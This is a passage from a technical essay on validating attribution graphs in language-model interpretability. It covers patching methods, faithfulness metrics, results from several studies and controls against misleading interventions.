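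Subtracting a unit at each layer during the run gives a different result. The first subtraction removes the unit at layer 2, so the layer-3 MLP outputs 0 by itself. The second subtraction lowers that output to −1, so the new total is also −1. This excess subtraction can become large over many layers. Constrained patching avoids it by setting both outputs to 0 directly, without letting the layer-3 MLP respond to the change at layer 2.

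The drawback is that nothing inside the range can respond. If the range covered the whole model, the researchers would fix every MLP output and learn nothing about how the model reacts. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features influence "DAG" mostly through features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of inhibiting "Analytics" to level off as they extended the range towards layer 13, then shrink as the range covered the features that pass the effect on. Some shrinkage is inevitable if the effect travels through intermediate steps, but the layer where it begins tests their prediction of where those steps are.

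Iterative patching lets features inside the range respond to the intervention. After the first change, the researcher recomputes the features that read from the altered layers, uses their new activations to calculate the next MLP outputs, and repeats this to the end of the range. The researcher then puts the resulting residual stream back into the original model. This method includes knock-on effects that constrained patching suppresses, but inside the range the replacement model produces them. Each round of encoding and decoding also adds error, which can cascade. For these reasons, Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph's edges.

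### Why direct effects almost always appear

Consider a target feature $t$ whose layer the patching range reaches. It reads a residual stream made of token embeddings, earlier MLP outputs, and whatever attention has copied from these. The researcher has fixed every one of those MLP outputs as well as the attention patterns. If the normalisation denominators are also fixed, the change in the target's pre-activation is

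$$\Delta h_t = (M-1)\,a_s\,w_{s \to t} = (M-1)\,A_{s \to t}$$

This is the edge weight from the graph multiplied by a number the researcher chose. If the edge is $+3$ and $M = -1$, the pre-activation falls by 6. The original model's MLPs do not affect this result, because the experiment has overwritten all the ones that could have.

Even a CLT filled with random vectors would pass this test, because each target would still change by exactly the amount its edge implied. If "Dallas" features drive "Texas" features in this test, the result therefore confirms only that the edge was calculated correctly.

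Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen, and guaranteed when the intervention layer is the same as the target's layer. If the intervention stops at an earlier layer, the target misses part of what the source would have written, and the MLPs in between can respond. But the experiment still sends the source's decoder vector towards the target's encoder vector, so a strong edge will usually have a visible effect.

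The same arithmetic can guarantee that a feature does *not* change. Features in layers before the change can't respond, because the model computes forward. A feature within the range also stays the same if it has no direct edge from the source. In the Dallas prompt, inhibiting "Dallas" left "say a capital" largely unaffected. This is evidence of separate branches only to the extent that the "say a capital" features come after the intervention layer. For those inside the range, the lack of an edge in the graph already guaranteed that they wouldn't change.

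*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that the graph's direct effects leave out a feature's influence on attention patterns. An intervention that also freezes attention can't reveal this omission. Lindsey and colleagues found a likely example of such influence in the prompts about "small", where the antonym features seem to promote "large" by changing where attention heads read from.

### An example with a hidden mechanism

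The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from a real model. Feature A is in layer 1 and has an activation of 2. It drives feature B, in layer 5, with a weight of 1.5, and B also receives 1 from another source. B drives feature C, in layer 9, with a weight of 0.5, and C receives a constant 1 as well. A writes only to layers 1 to 4 and has no direct edge to C. Every feature has a threshold of zero, so

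$$B = 2 \times 1.5 + 1 = 4, \qquad C = 4 \times 0.5 + 1 = 3$$

A researcher now reverses A, from 2 to −2. B's pre-activation becomes $-2 \times 1.5 + 1 = -2$, which is below the threshold, so B falls from 4 to 0. The graph predicts that C, without B's contribution, will fall from 3 to 1.

Suppose the original model also has a backup mechanism for which the dictionary has no feature. It is idle on the normal prompt, but when B is low, it adds 1.8 to C. Such a mechanism is plausible, since Ameisen and colleagues warn that inactive components might correct for a change and dampen its effect. The researcher's results then depend on how they intervene:

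| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Graph's prediction | 0 | 1 |
| Constrained patching through layer 4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Constrained patching through layer 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Iterative patching through layer 8 | 0 | 1 |

B is 0 in every row, so measuring it doesn't reveal the problem. Measuring C reveals it when the range ends at layer 4, because the original MLPs in layers 5 to 8 can then respond and the backup mechanism switches on. The model's output would also reveal it. If each unit of C added 2 to a token's score, the graph would predict a drop of 4, but the researcher would see a drop of 0.4.

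When the range extends to layer 8, C stays at 3, but this adds no evidence against the graph. C would stay at 3 even if the graph were completely correct, because the MLPs that should have passed on B's fall are fixed and C has no direct connection to A.

Iterative patching produces the opposite error. It uses the dictionary to calculate B and then C, so it repeats the graph's steps and gets the same result. The result would differ if the dictionary had a feature for the backup mechanism, because iterative patching can switch on features that were inactive at first.

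The last row matters in practice because the open library *circuit-tracer* uses iterative patching by default, although it also offers constrained patching and direct-effects patching. A researcher therefore needs to report the method and the range along with the result. It also helps to state which model's computation produced the effect. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* describes its causal tests as interventions on the replacement model. In *circuit-tracer*, however, `ReplacementModel` is a software object that holds both the original model and its transcoders, so readers cannot tell from the phrase alone which model produced an effect.

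### Where the original model can disagree

Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways features after the intervention layer can behave differently from the graph's predictions. A direct effect may be real but too weak to overcome other mechanisms that the graph omits. Or a chain of effects may not exist in the original model, because the replacement model produced the same output through a different mechanism. The hidden mechanism in the example illustrates the first case, on the edge from B to C.

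The acronym experiments contain a real version of that chain. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for a word, the features for saying its first letter weakened. These first-letter features are in B's position in the example, so their weakening tells us little. The "say DA_" features also weakened when the researchers inhibited either "Digital" or "Analytics". This result is more informative to the extent that the effect passed through the first-letter features and the model was free to respond along the way. The reported percentages don't separate these two kinds of result. The researchers also chose the range separately for each group, taking the one with the largest effect on the output.

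Lindsey and colleagues consider the model's output the most important source of validation, with good reason, since an output is easy to interpret and a researcher can read it without the dictionary. But some changes in the output follow almost automatically from the intervention. A feature is labelled "say Austin" partly because its decoder vector raises the score of "Austin". If a researcher reverses the feature and "Austin" becomes less likely, they have mostly measured the decoder vector again. The output is a better test when the researcher intervenes several steps earlier and the original model has to compute the remaining steps.

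One of Lindsey and colleagues' own predictions failed on this measure. In the Batkin graph, features for unfamiliar names promote "can't answer" features, which lead the model to decline. Injecting the unfamiliar-name features into the question about Michael Jordan should therefore make Haiku decline to answer, but it did not. The features for knowing the answer may have been strong enough to outweigh the injected ones. Lindsey and colleagues took the failure as a sign that they had identified only part of the mechanism. If they had measured only the direct effect on the "can't answer" features, within the patching range, they would have counted the prediction as a success.

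### Interventions on 36 + 59

The methods paper's most detailed interventions use the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with 95. According to the graph, the model computes the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately.

On the ones-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 promote a "_6 + _9" feature, where the underscore stands for any digit. This feature promotes "sum = _5". On the low-precision path, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 promote a feature for adding numbers of about that size, which promotes "sum ~92", meaning a sum near 92. These paths and one of intermediate precision combine in features for a sum ending in 95 and in the output. Other researchers have found that language models add by combining rough rules of this kind.

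Ameisen and colleagues reversed each group of features in turn and measured all the later groups. Inhibiting either ones-digit input suppressed the whole ones-digit path, including "_6 + _9", "sum = _5" and "sum = _95". The magnitude path and "sum ~92" stayed mostly intact. Inhibiting the low-precision features for either number suppressed the low-precision path and the sum features that depend on it, but not the ones-digit path.

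The drop in "_6 + _9" is a direct effect and nearly automatic. The later drops depend more on the model, though some of these features may also have direct edges from the inputs. The outputs are better evidence that the two paths are separate. Haiku confidently answered 98 when the "6" features were suppressed, and it answered 91 when the "9" features were suppressed. Both answers have the wrong last digit but the right tens digit, as expected if another path supplies the approximate size. If a single mechanism had produced the whole number, suppressing part of it could easily have changed the tens digit too.

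The last digits are harder to explain. Ameisen and colleagues observe that 98 ends in 8, the ones digit of 9 + 9, as though the model had used the remaining "9" twice. By the same logic, suppressing the "9" features should leave 6 + 6 and produce 92, but the model answered 91. They conclude that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt".

That caution is justified, because the graph has no step in which the model adds the remaining digit to itself. The rule was an explanation of the first answer, and it failed on the second. One match is weak evidence for the rule. If each wrong digit were equally likely, the rule would fit at least one of the two answers by chance with a probability of $1 - (8/9)^2$, or about 21%, and the researchers could also have noticed some other pattern in the digits. The failure doesn't count against the claim that there are separate paths, which implies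 only that the last digit should become unreliable.

Interventions further along the ones-digit path made the answer less precise. When the researchers reversed the "_6 + _9" features, the model's probability spread over a range of about 5 around the answer. Reversing "sum = _95" spread it over a wider band, which they think may come from the "sum ~92" features. One would expect a spread around the right value if the interventions leave the approximate size intact, but the graph implied no particular width, so the observed widths could not contradict it.

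Lindsey and colleagues ran a sharper test of the "_6 + _9" step on text that is not about arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts the year 1995. It appears to calculate 36 + 1959, 1959 being the year before the journal was founded, and the same "_6 + _9" feature is active. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but it changed the prediction indirectly, through the sum features. When the researchers replaced "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9", the predicted year became 1998.

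The final 8 is much better evidence here than it was in 98. Nine plus nine ends in 8, so the hypothesis predicted that digit, and any other digit would have been evidence against it. The change also had to pass through later steps that the researchers did not set.

### Ranking the outcomes

These cases suggest a rough order, from results that could not have refuted the graph to those that could easily have done so:

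| Result | Could it have refuted the graph? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A feature inside the range changes as its direct edge implies | No | B falls from 4 to 0 |
| A token becomes less likely when its own output features are reversed | Hardly | "say Austin" and "Austin" |
| The answer changes after an earlier feature is inhibited | A little, since general damage could also change it | A wrong answer of any kind to 36 + 59 |
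| Features after the range weaken on one path and hold steady on another | Yes, if the MLPs in between were free to respond | C in the example, with a range ending at layer 4 |
| The answer changes to one that the hypothesis picks out | Yes, very easily | 1998 in the *Polymer* citation |

Some interventions test a graph only partially. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and severe abdominal pain, and asked for one further symptom to check. Haiku's answer was visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, which the prompt did not name. The graph contained features for preeclampsia and weaker support for a disorder of the bile system. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the bile disorder. This change is more specific than general damage to the model would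 produce, and it fits the graph well. But the graph did not predict decreased appetite in particular, and several other symptoms would also have fitted.

The ranking is about refuting the whole hypothesis, which includes labels as well as connections. Someone who had read only the labels could have guessed that replacing "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9" would produce an 8. The drop in the intermediate sum features supports the connections. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test that separates the connections from the labels. CLT features can be active on similar text and promote similar tokens, yet have different effects when a researcher intervenes on them. Their labels then can't be used to predict how the effects will differ, so a graph that predicts the difference correctly must do so through its connections.

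## How well attribution graphs predict the effects of interventions

The interventions on Dallas and on 36 + 59 each tested a mechanism that researchers had already chosen as interesting. To judge how far to trust a new graph before anyone has tested it, we need to know how often graphs correctly predict the effects of interventions.

### Faithfulness and its neighbours

Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how closely the replacement model's responses to interventions match the original model's. The two models' outputs matching before any intervention is not evidence of faithfulness, because error nodes guarantee that match.

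A more complete graph is not necessarily more faithful to the original model, since researchers compute completeness from the graph without intervening on that model. Ameisen and colleagues also use a stricter replacement score, the share of influence on the output that they can trace to the input tokens. On one prompt, their cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and per-layer transcoders with the same number of features scored 0.37. But when they perturbed the models, the two kinds of transcoder predicted the direction of the original model's response about equally well.

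An attribution graph can also be correct when it includes a mechanism that isn't necessary for the output. If a model reaches an answer by two parallel routes, it may still give the answer after a researcher removes one of them. Ameisen and colleagues often see mechanisms cooperate in this way, so they consider necessity too restrictive a criterion.

To measure faithfulness, researchers need to test many predictions, including ones they did not choose for being interesting. If only one in five of a method's predictions were correct, a researcher who tested ten independent predictions would still find at least one success with a probability of $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Readers who saw only that success could not tell the method from a reliable one. Testing every feature in a graph keeps researchers from choosing which predictions to test, and lets them compare the graph with simpler ways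 of making the same predictions.

### Ablating every feature

Ameisen and colleagues used 20 prompts to test how well attribution graphs predict the effects of interventions. They ablated each feature with constrained patching and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They compared three predictors of this change: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the output, and its influence along paths of every length.

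Influence predicted the change best, direct edges second best, and activation worst. Multi-step paths therefore carry information about the original model that direct edges don't. But KL divergence does not distinguish a feature that promotes the model's answer from one that suppresses it, so this test is better evidence for the graph's ranking of features than for its account of what they do.

A second test, also on 20 prompts, examined the effects of features on one another. The researchers ablated every feature in each graph and recorded how much the activation of each later feature changed, as a fraction of its original value. The average Spearman correlation between these changes and the influences in the graph was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 if pairs with more influence always have larger effects and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. In the plots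 for three example prompts, relatively few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or the reverse.

This is a good result for a method not tuned to predict ablations, but the test was fairly lenient. It scored rankings, which can be right even when the predicted sizes are badly wrong. It also used absolute values on both sides, because influence has no sign, so a graph with the sign of every edge reversed would have scored the same 0.72.

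### How much of the 0.72 was guaranteed

Some of the correlation probably comes from direct effects that constrained patching guarantees. This is an inference from the test's design, because Ameisen and colleagues report one average for all pairs.

A feature in layer $i$ was ablated while the MLP outputs in layers $i$ to $i+2$ were held fixed. This guarantees the direct effect on a target in layer $i+1$, $i+2$ or $i+3$, provided that the normalisation denominators are fixed too.

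The CLT for the 18-layer model has 17 layers, which makes 136 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. In 45 of these, the layers are at most three apart, which is the range where the direct effect is guaranteed. If active features were spread evenly over the layers, about a third of the tested feature pairs would be in this range.

Other parts of the design can make the graph look less accurate than it is. Influence includes paths through intermediate features, and constrained patching blocks many of these paths within its range. Two nearby features with a strong indirect path and no direct edge would therefore show high influence and no measured effect, even if the graph were perfect. Influence and measured effect also use different scales. If a target receives +6 from one source and −4 from another, the first source supplies 60% of the input by absolute value, but ablating it removes 100%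 of the target's activation.

The 0.72 correlation could therefore overstate or understate how well the graph predicts knock-on effects. A separate correlation for targets in layer $i+4$ and later would be more informative. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of range arbitrary and cite Miller and colleagues' warning that measures of circuit faithfulness can depend heavily on seemingly minor details of the ablation.

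### Making the same change in both models

The third test compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original model. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both at a single token position, with attention patterns frozen in both, and recorded how the internal activity changed at each later layer. They added random directions, added the encoder vectors of features, or changed features in an earlier layer. They consider changing earlier features the most realistic of the three. The model may hardly use a random direction, and the replacement model is most sensitive to the directions of the encoder vectors.

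Let $\delta$ be the change in the original model and $\hat{\delta}$ the change in the replacement. Cosine similarity measures whether they point the same way, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for unrelated ones. The normalised squared error also depends on their sizes. If $r$ is the length of $\hat{\delta}$ divided by the length of $\delta$, and $c$ is their cosine similarity, then

$$\frac{\|\hat{\delta} - \delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

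Predicting no change gives an error of 1. One layer after the intervention, the researchers found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and an error of about 0.4. These numbers are consistent, since the formula gives exactly 0.4 when $c = 0.8$ and the predicted and actual changes are equal in size. In the detailed results, the similarity ranges from roughly 0.6 to 0.8 depending on the layer and the perturbation, so 0.8 is at the favourable end.

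In later layers, the predicted direction gets gradually less accurate, and the predicted size can be far off. For example, with a cosine similarity of 0.7 and a predicted change three times too large, the error would be 5.8, compared with 1 for predicting no change. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a perturbation and the local replacement model does not.

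Larger dictionaries reconstruct the original model's activity better, but the largest were slightly less faithful in the direction of intervention effects and had larger errors in their size. This is evidence against the hope that better reconstruction will automatically bring faithfulness.

### A similar test on image generators

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied circuit tracing to FLUX.1[schnell], which generates images by removing noise in four steps. The model processes image and text in separate streams that exchange information through attention. The researchers trained a transcoder for each stream in 16 of the model's layers. Each graph explains the pre-activation of one chosen feature, not the finished image.

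A test of 86 graphs ablated the 30 most influential features in each, one at a time, in the original model. Each ablation subtracted the feature's contribution from one MLP's output at one position and let the rest of the model, including attention, run normally. The MLPs between source and target could therefore respond, which makes this a better test of indirect effects than one that holds three layers of outputs fixed, although strong direct edges still have an advantage.

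Thirty features form 870 ordered pairs, but at least half run backwards through the model, where no effect is possible. Mazur and colleagues discarded pairs whose influence and effect were both practically zero, so these easy agreements did not raise the score. They later repeated the test on two other image generators.

| Model and type of target | Graphs | Median Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
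| FLUX.1[schnell], image features | 51 | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], text features | 35 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.1[dev], image features | 80 | 0.64 |
| SD3.5-medium, image features | 80 | 0.57 |

The first figure is close to the 0.72 for language models, and Mazur and colleagues consider the two comparable, though they note that the tests were not identical. Among the 51 graphs for image features, the correlation ranged widely, from 0.35 to 0.90, so a researcher cannot infer from a high median that a particular graph predicts the effects of interventions well.

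The text results also show that a more complete graph is not always more faithful. Features accounted for 84% of the quantity that the text graphs explain, compared with 46% for the image graphs, yet the text graphs ranked the effects of ablations less accurately.

The graphs were best at identifying the few strongest effects. The median Pearson correlation, which gives large values more weight, was 0.78 for image features and 0.76 for text features. Among pairs with low or middling influence, actual effects could differ by a factor of ten or more even when the predicted influence was nearly the same. The test excluded weaker features, outside the top 30. The 86 targets also came from the researchers' own case studies, so they are not a random sample of what the model computes.

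### Features near the cutoff

A prediction can also fail because of the rule a dictionary uses to select active features. Some dictionaries use TopK, in which the encoder scores every feature, the $k$ highest positive scores become activations, and all other features are set to zero. The standard prediction assumes that an intervention doesn't change which features are active.

The standard prediction can get the scores exactly right and still miss nearly all of the change in activations. For example, let $k = 2$ and let three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, so that their activations are 5, 3 and 0. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, the standard prediction is that the activations become 5, 2.8 and 0. But the third feature now outranks the second, so the activations become 5, 0 and 2.9.

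Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often intervening on one feature changes which features are active at the next layer. The study used five public pairs of TopK sparse autoencoder dictionaries for two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Zeroing a feature changed the set of active features in 74 to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the squared change in activations. Reducing a feature's activation by only a tenth changed the set in 19 to 25% of cases.

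Li then proposed a margin graph, which adds the predicted change to the score of every feature, including inactive ones, and applies the TopK rule again. On one Pythia-70M pair, the median prediction error after zeroing a feature fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

The margin graph predicted the model's output less well than the standard graph did. Li tested this by writing the predicted activations back into the model and measuring its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. When decoded, the features that switched on or off produced a larger change than the model itself made. Much of the jump therefore comes from the dictionary's selection rule, and a graph can correctly predict which features will be active but still poorly predict what the model will do.

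It is unclear how far this applies to the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The CLT behind those graphs uses JumpReLU, while Li tested TopK dictionaries and one ReLU pair. JumpReLU activations jump at a threshold, and TopK activations can jump too, but under JumpReLU one feature's rise does not push another out. ReLU has no jump, and in the ReLU pair, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

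### Co-activation is a poor guide to effects

Attribution graphs have many weaknesses as predictors of an intervention's effects, but they are much better than choosing features by how closely their activity correlates with a behaviour. Researchers often choose features this way, then steer or ablate them on the assumption that they cause the behaviour.

Natural prompts may contain no evidence about that assumption. Suppose two features always have the same activation on natural prompts, and one model's output depends only on the first feature while another's depends only on the second. The two models behave identically on those prompts, so no statistic computed from them can tell the models apart. Ablating the first feature can, because it changes the output of only one model.

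Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this point and test the alternative, which is to use the model's gradient. If $H$ is the model's activity, $F(H)$ the score of the answer and $\Delta(H)$ the change that an intervention makes to $H$, the predicted average effect is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{T}\, \nabla F(H)\right]$$

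The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ describes how the output responds to a small change in any direction, including directions in which natural prompts never vary.

In tests on four pairs of a language model and a sparse autoencoder, gradients correctly predicted whether ablating a single feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97% of the cases where the ablation had some effect. A linear probe, fitted to how the output varied with the feature's activity, predicted the right direction in only 17 to 35% of these cases. That is worse than guessing, probably in part because the probe used only the feature's activity at the last token position. If a feature was active only at earlier positions, the probe predicted no change, which could not match the direction of the actual effect.

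In one example, Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

The edges of an attribution graph are also based on derivatives, which is a reason to prefer them to co-activation as a source of hypotheses. However, the 91 to 97% that Guo and colleagues report does not carry over to graphs, because they took gradients through the original model, while attribution graphs are computed with gradients through the local replacement model. Their argument does apply to feature labels, which researchers base largely on the text where a feature is active. A label may correctly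 describe when a feature is active but be wrong about what it does.

### Why coarse tests succeed when fine predictions fail

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the decline in faithfulness over several layers seems at odds with the success of their case studies. Much of the difference arises because the case studies tested only coarse predictions. The researchers usually perturbed a whole group of features, at whichever layers gave the largest effect, and checked whether other groups, or the output, moved in the expected direction. In principle a graph makes a prediction for every feature at every layer, and these experiments left most of those predictions untested.

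For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from "sport" and another from Jordan's name, and both lead to "basketball". When the researchers inhibited a group of features on either path, the score for "basketball" changed a lot and the group on the other path changed comparatively little. This supports the claim that the two paths are parallel, but it would have done so equally well if the graph had been wrong about the strength of every edge by a factor of two.

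Grouping also averages out errors. The "say D_" group in the acronym example contains six features. Suppose a graph predicted equal effects for all six and got the sign of each right 70% of the time, with independent, normally distributed errors. It would then get the sign of their combined effect right about 90% of the time. Testing only the group would therefore make the graph look much more accurate than testing the features separately.

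Researchers can also vary the strength of an intervention, which makes a hypothesis harder to refute. Reversing "say _A", a group with a single feature, had only a minor effect on the output of the 18-layer model, but an effect appeared at five times that strength. If a hypothesis specifies only the direction of an effect, researchers can raise the strength until they see a change. A hypothesis that specified the size of the effect at a given strength could fail at the first attempt.

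Averaging helps only if the errors are independent. If the dictionary lacks a feature for a backup mechanism that compensates for all six "say D_" features, the six predictions will be wrong in the same direction, and adding them will not cancel the error.

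## Other explanations for a successful intervention and the controls against them

If changing a feature changes a model's output, that feature's activity can affect the output. A circuit hypothesis is the stronger claim that the model normally reaches its answer through that feature. An intervention can succeed through a process that plays no part in the normal computation, and it can fail even when the mechanism is real. To tell these cases apart, researchers need controls, which are extra measurements whose results depend on which explanation is right.

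### General damage

An intervention can easily stop a language model from giving its original answer. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried to replace one answer with another in Gemma-2-2B. On a prompt about a city in Indiana, for example, they suppressed features for Indiana and Indianapolis and amplified features for Minnesota and Saint Paul. They then repeated the swaps with the same number of random features from the same layers, chosen from outside the groups they had labelled with relevant concepts.

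On US capitals, swapping the chosen features removed the original answer 93% of the time, but swapping random features removed it 83% of the time. On three other kinds of question, random features removed the original answer more often than the chosen ones: 88% against 64% for book authors, 87% against 64% for company founders, and 74% against 38% for painters. So if "Austin" disappears when a researcher suppresses "Texas" features, that is very weak evidence that the model used those features to produce the answer.

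Birardi and Paulo explain that an intervention can suppress an answer just by disrupting the computation, but to produce a new answer it has to make that answer more likely than every alternative. The basic control for damage is to repeat the intervention on matched random features. This control works best when the hypothesis predicts a particular new answer.

### Strengths outside the normal range

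An intervention may also work only because it is so strong. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of strengths as "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". They used negative multiples and often injected features at activations well above their typical values.

In the acronym example, the "say _A" group needed a multiplier of $M=-5$, which subtracts six times the group's normal contribution, before the output clearly changed. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to the group having only one feature and acting on the output mostly through the "say DA_" group.

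Their general explanation for such strong steering is that an intervention captures only part of a mechanism, even when the features play the expected role. Several features may share a role, and the researcher may have found only some of them. Constrained patching also suppresses knock-on effects within its range, so it can't measure a feature's entire effect. Strong steering may compensate for these missing parts.

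But strong steering can also change the output for unrelated reasons. Because the model rescales its residual stream, a very large injected vector makes every other signal relatively weaker. A researcher who sees an effect only at high strength can't tell from that result alone whether the steering compensated for missing features or suppressed the rest of the computation.

A good control is to measure the intervention's effect at several strengths, starting within the feature's normal range of activity, and to apply changes of the same size to matched features. If the hypothesis is right, the predicted answer should start to gain probability at moderate strengths, before the output becomes incoherent.

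Birardi and Paulo's results show that too strong an intervention can hide an effect that a weaker one would produce. They started by amplifying features by a factor of 20, a common default for steering single features, and tried other strengths when a swap failed. The successful strengths clustered around 2.4 and 6.9. When they tried factors of 50, 100 and 200 on 80 near misses, none succeeded. In swaps towards Oklahoma, a factor of 20 typically made the model begin with "AddTagHelper", a fragment of computer code, but reducing the factor to 5 rescued 37 of 42 swaps.

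### Pathways the model does not normally use

A successful intervention can also create its own route to the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, study this problem in subspace patching, where a researcher copies activity from one prompt to another along a single direction. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length 1, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far the activity on prompts $A$ and $B$ extends along it, patching from $A$ into $B$ gives

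$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \text{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

Their toy network copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units have values $(x, 0, x)$, which are multiplied by 0, 2 and 1 and added to give the output. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because its value is always zero. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

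Suppose a researcher runs the network on $x=1$ and patches in activity from $x=5$ along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, a mixture of the first two units. The hidden values become

$$(1,0,1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3,2,1)$$

and the output is $0\times3 + 2\times2 + 1\times1 = 5$. This is exactly what the network would output for $x=5$, so the patch looks like a complete success. But the third unit hasn't changed. The patch took information from the disconnected unit and used it to switch on the dormant one, which no ordinary input does.

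Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. Their test sentences introduce two people and stop just as one gives something to the other, so the next word should be the recipient's name. Optimisation found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Much of the direction was disconnected from the output. Their control removes the disconnected part of a direction and patches along the rest. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on information that the model does not pass on.

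Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about distributed representations. They also argue that the control rules out good explanations. In the toy network, the correct direction is the third unit, $(0,0,1)$. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

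That calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues' code restores it to length 1, and that this makes the supposed illusion larger. In this example, restoring the length has the opposite effect, and patching along the rescaled vector gives an output of 5. However, the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ then passes the control too, because when a network has one output, that output depends on only one direction. The toy network is therefore too small to settle whether the control works.

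Wu and colleagues also object that, in GPT-2, the MLP directions changed the answer as intended in at most 4.2% of cases, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had used a more lenient measure, the change in the difference between the two names' scores. The objection weakens the claim that the problem is common in real models, but the toy network still shows that a patch can succeed completely through a route the model never uses.

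The danger is probably smaller for transcoder features. Researchers don't train them to have a chosen effect on the output, and the features write to the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider patching less prone to this problem. But a strong injection could still activate a dormant route. To check, a researcher can compare the model's activity after the intervention with its activity on a natural prompt. In the Dallas experiment, injecting "California" should bring the later features to roughly the levels they reach on the Oakland prompt. If the model outputs "Sacramento" while those features stay low, it probably used another route.

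### Losing the reconstruction error with the feature

Some ablations remove more than the researcher intended. Suppose a researcher replaces an MLP's output $y$ with the transcoder's estimate $\hat{y}$, minus the contribution $a\,d$ of one feature, where $a$ is its activation and $d$ its decoder vector. With $e$ as the reconstruction error, the change is

$$(\hat{y} - a\,d) - y = -a\,d - e$$

The experiment has removed the error along with the feature. Removing the error alone can change the answer, and often does in the replacement model, which drops the errors at every layer.

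Researchers can control for the effect of removing the reconstruction error by using the unmodified reconstruction as the baseline, so that both runs lack the error, or by adding the error back after changing the feature. Constrained patching does the latter, because it starts from the MLP's true output.

Adding the error back creates the opposite risk, that the measured effect is too small. The error may contain part of the same concept, which the dictionary failed to assign to the feature, and that part of the mechanism would survive the ablation. This may be another reason zeroing features so often fails to change the output.

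### Compensation

A real mechanism can also appear unimportant because other parts of the model take over. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that ablating a component of a language model can activate later backup components that are normally dormant. The output then changes less than it would without them. Makelov and colleagues also mention that the model may represent the same information in a second place, which the intervention leaves untouched.

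One control is to ablate the component twice, once with all later components fixed at their normal activity and once with them free to respond. If the correct answer's score falls by 4 in the first run but only by 1 in the second, the later components have made up the other 3. The researcher should then look for components that became active only after the ablation and ablate them together with the original one. If the score now falls by about 4, this is good evidence of a backup.

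The run with fixed components can't confirm the circuit by itself, because it prevents those components from responding to the intervention. It only helps to interpret a weak result in the free run. A failed intervention is weaker evidence against a mechanism if the researcher hasn't checked whether other components compensated for it.

### Hypothesis tests for whole circuits

A control is more useful when researchers have decided how to judge its result. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Claudia Shi and colleagues turned the usual claims about a circuit into statistical tests. They worked with circuits for whole tasks, made of components such as attention heads, and did not use attribution graphs.

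Their three strict tests each take a desirable property as the null hypothesis, the claim that a test tries to reject:

- *The circuit preserves the behaviour.* On a random input, the circuit alone and the full model are equally likely to do better than the other.
- *The behaviour is localised in the circuit.* After researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's performance.
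- *The circuit is minimal.* Removing any of its connections has a larger effect than removing an irrelevant connection that the researchers added at random.

Rejecting any of these null hypotheses counts against the circuit. Failing to reject them is weaker evidence in its favour, since a test with too little data will also fail to reject. Shi and colleagues therefore added more flexible tests that compare the circuit with random ones. Their null hypotheses are that the proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour no better than a random circuit, and that removing it does no more harm than removing a random one. Rejecting these supports the circuit, though these tests are much easier to pass.

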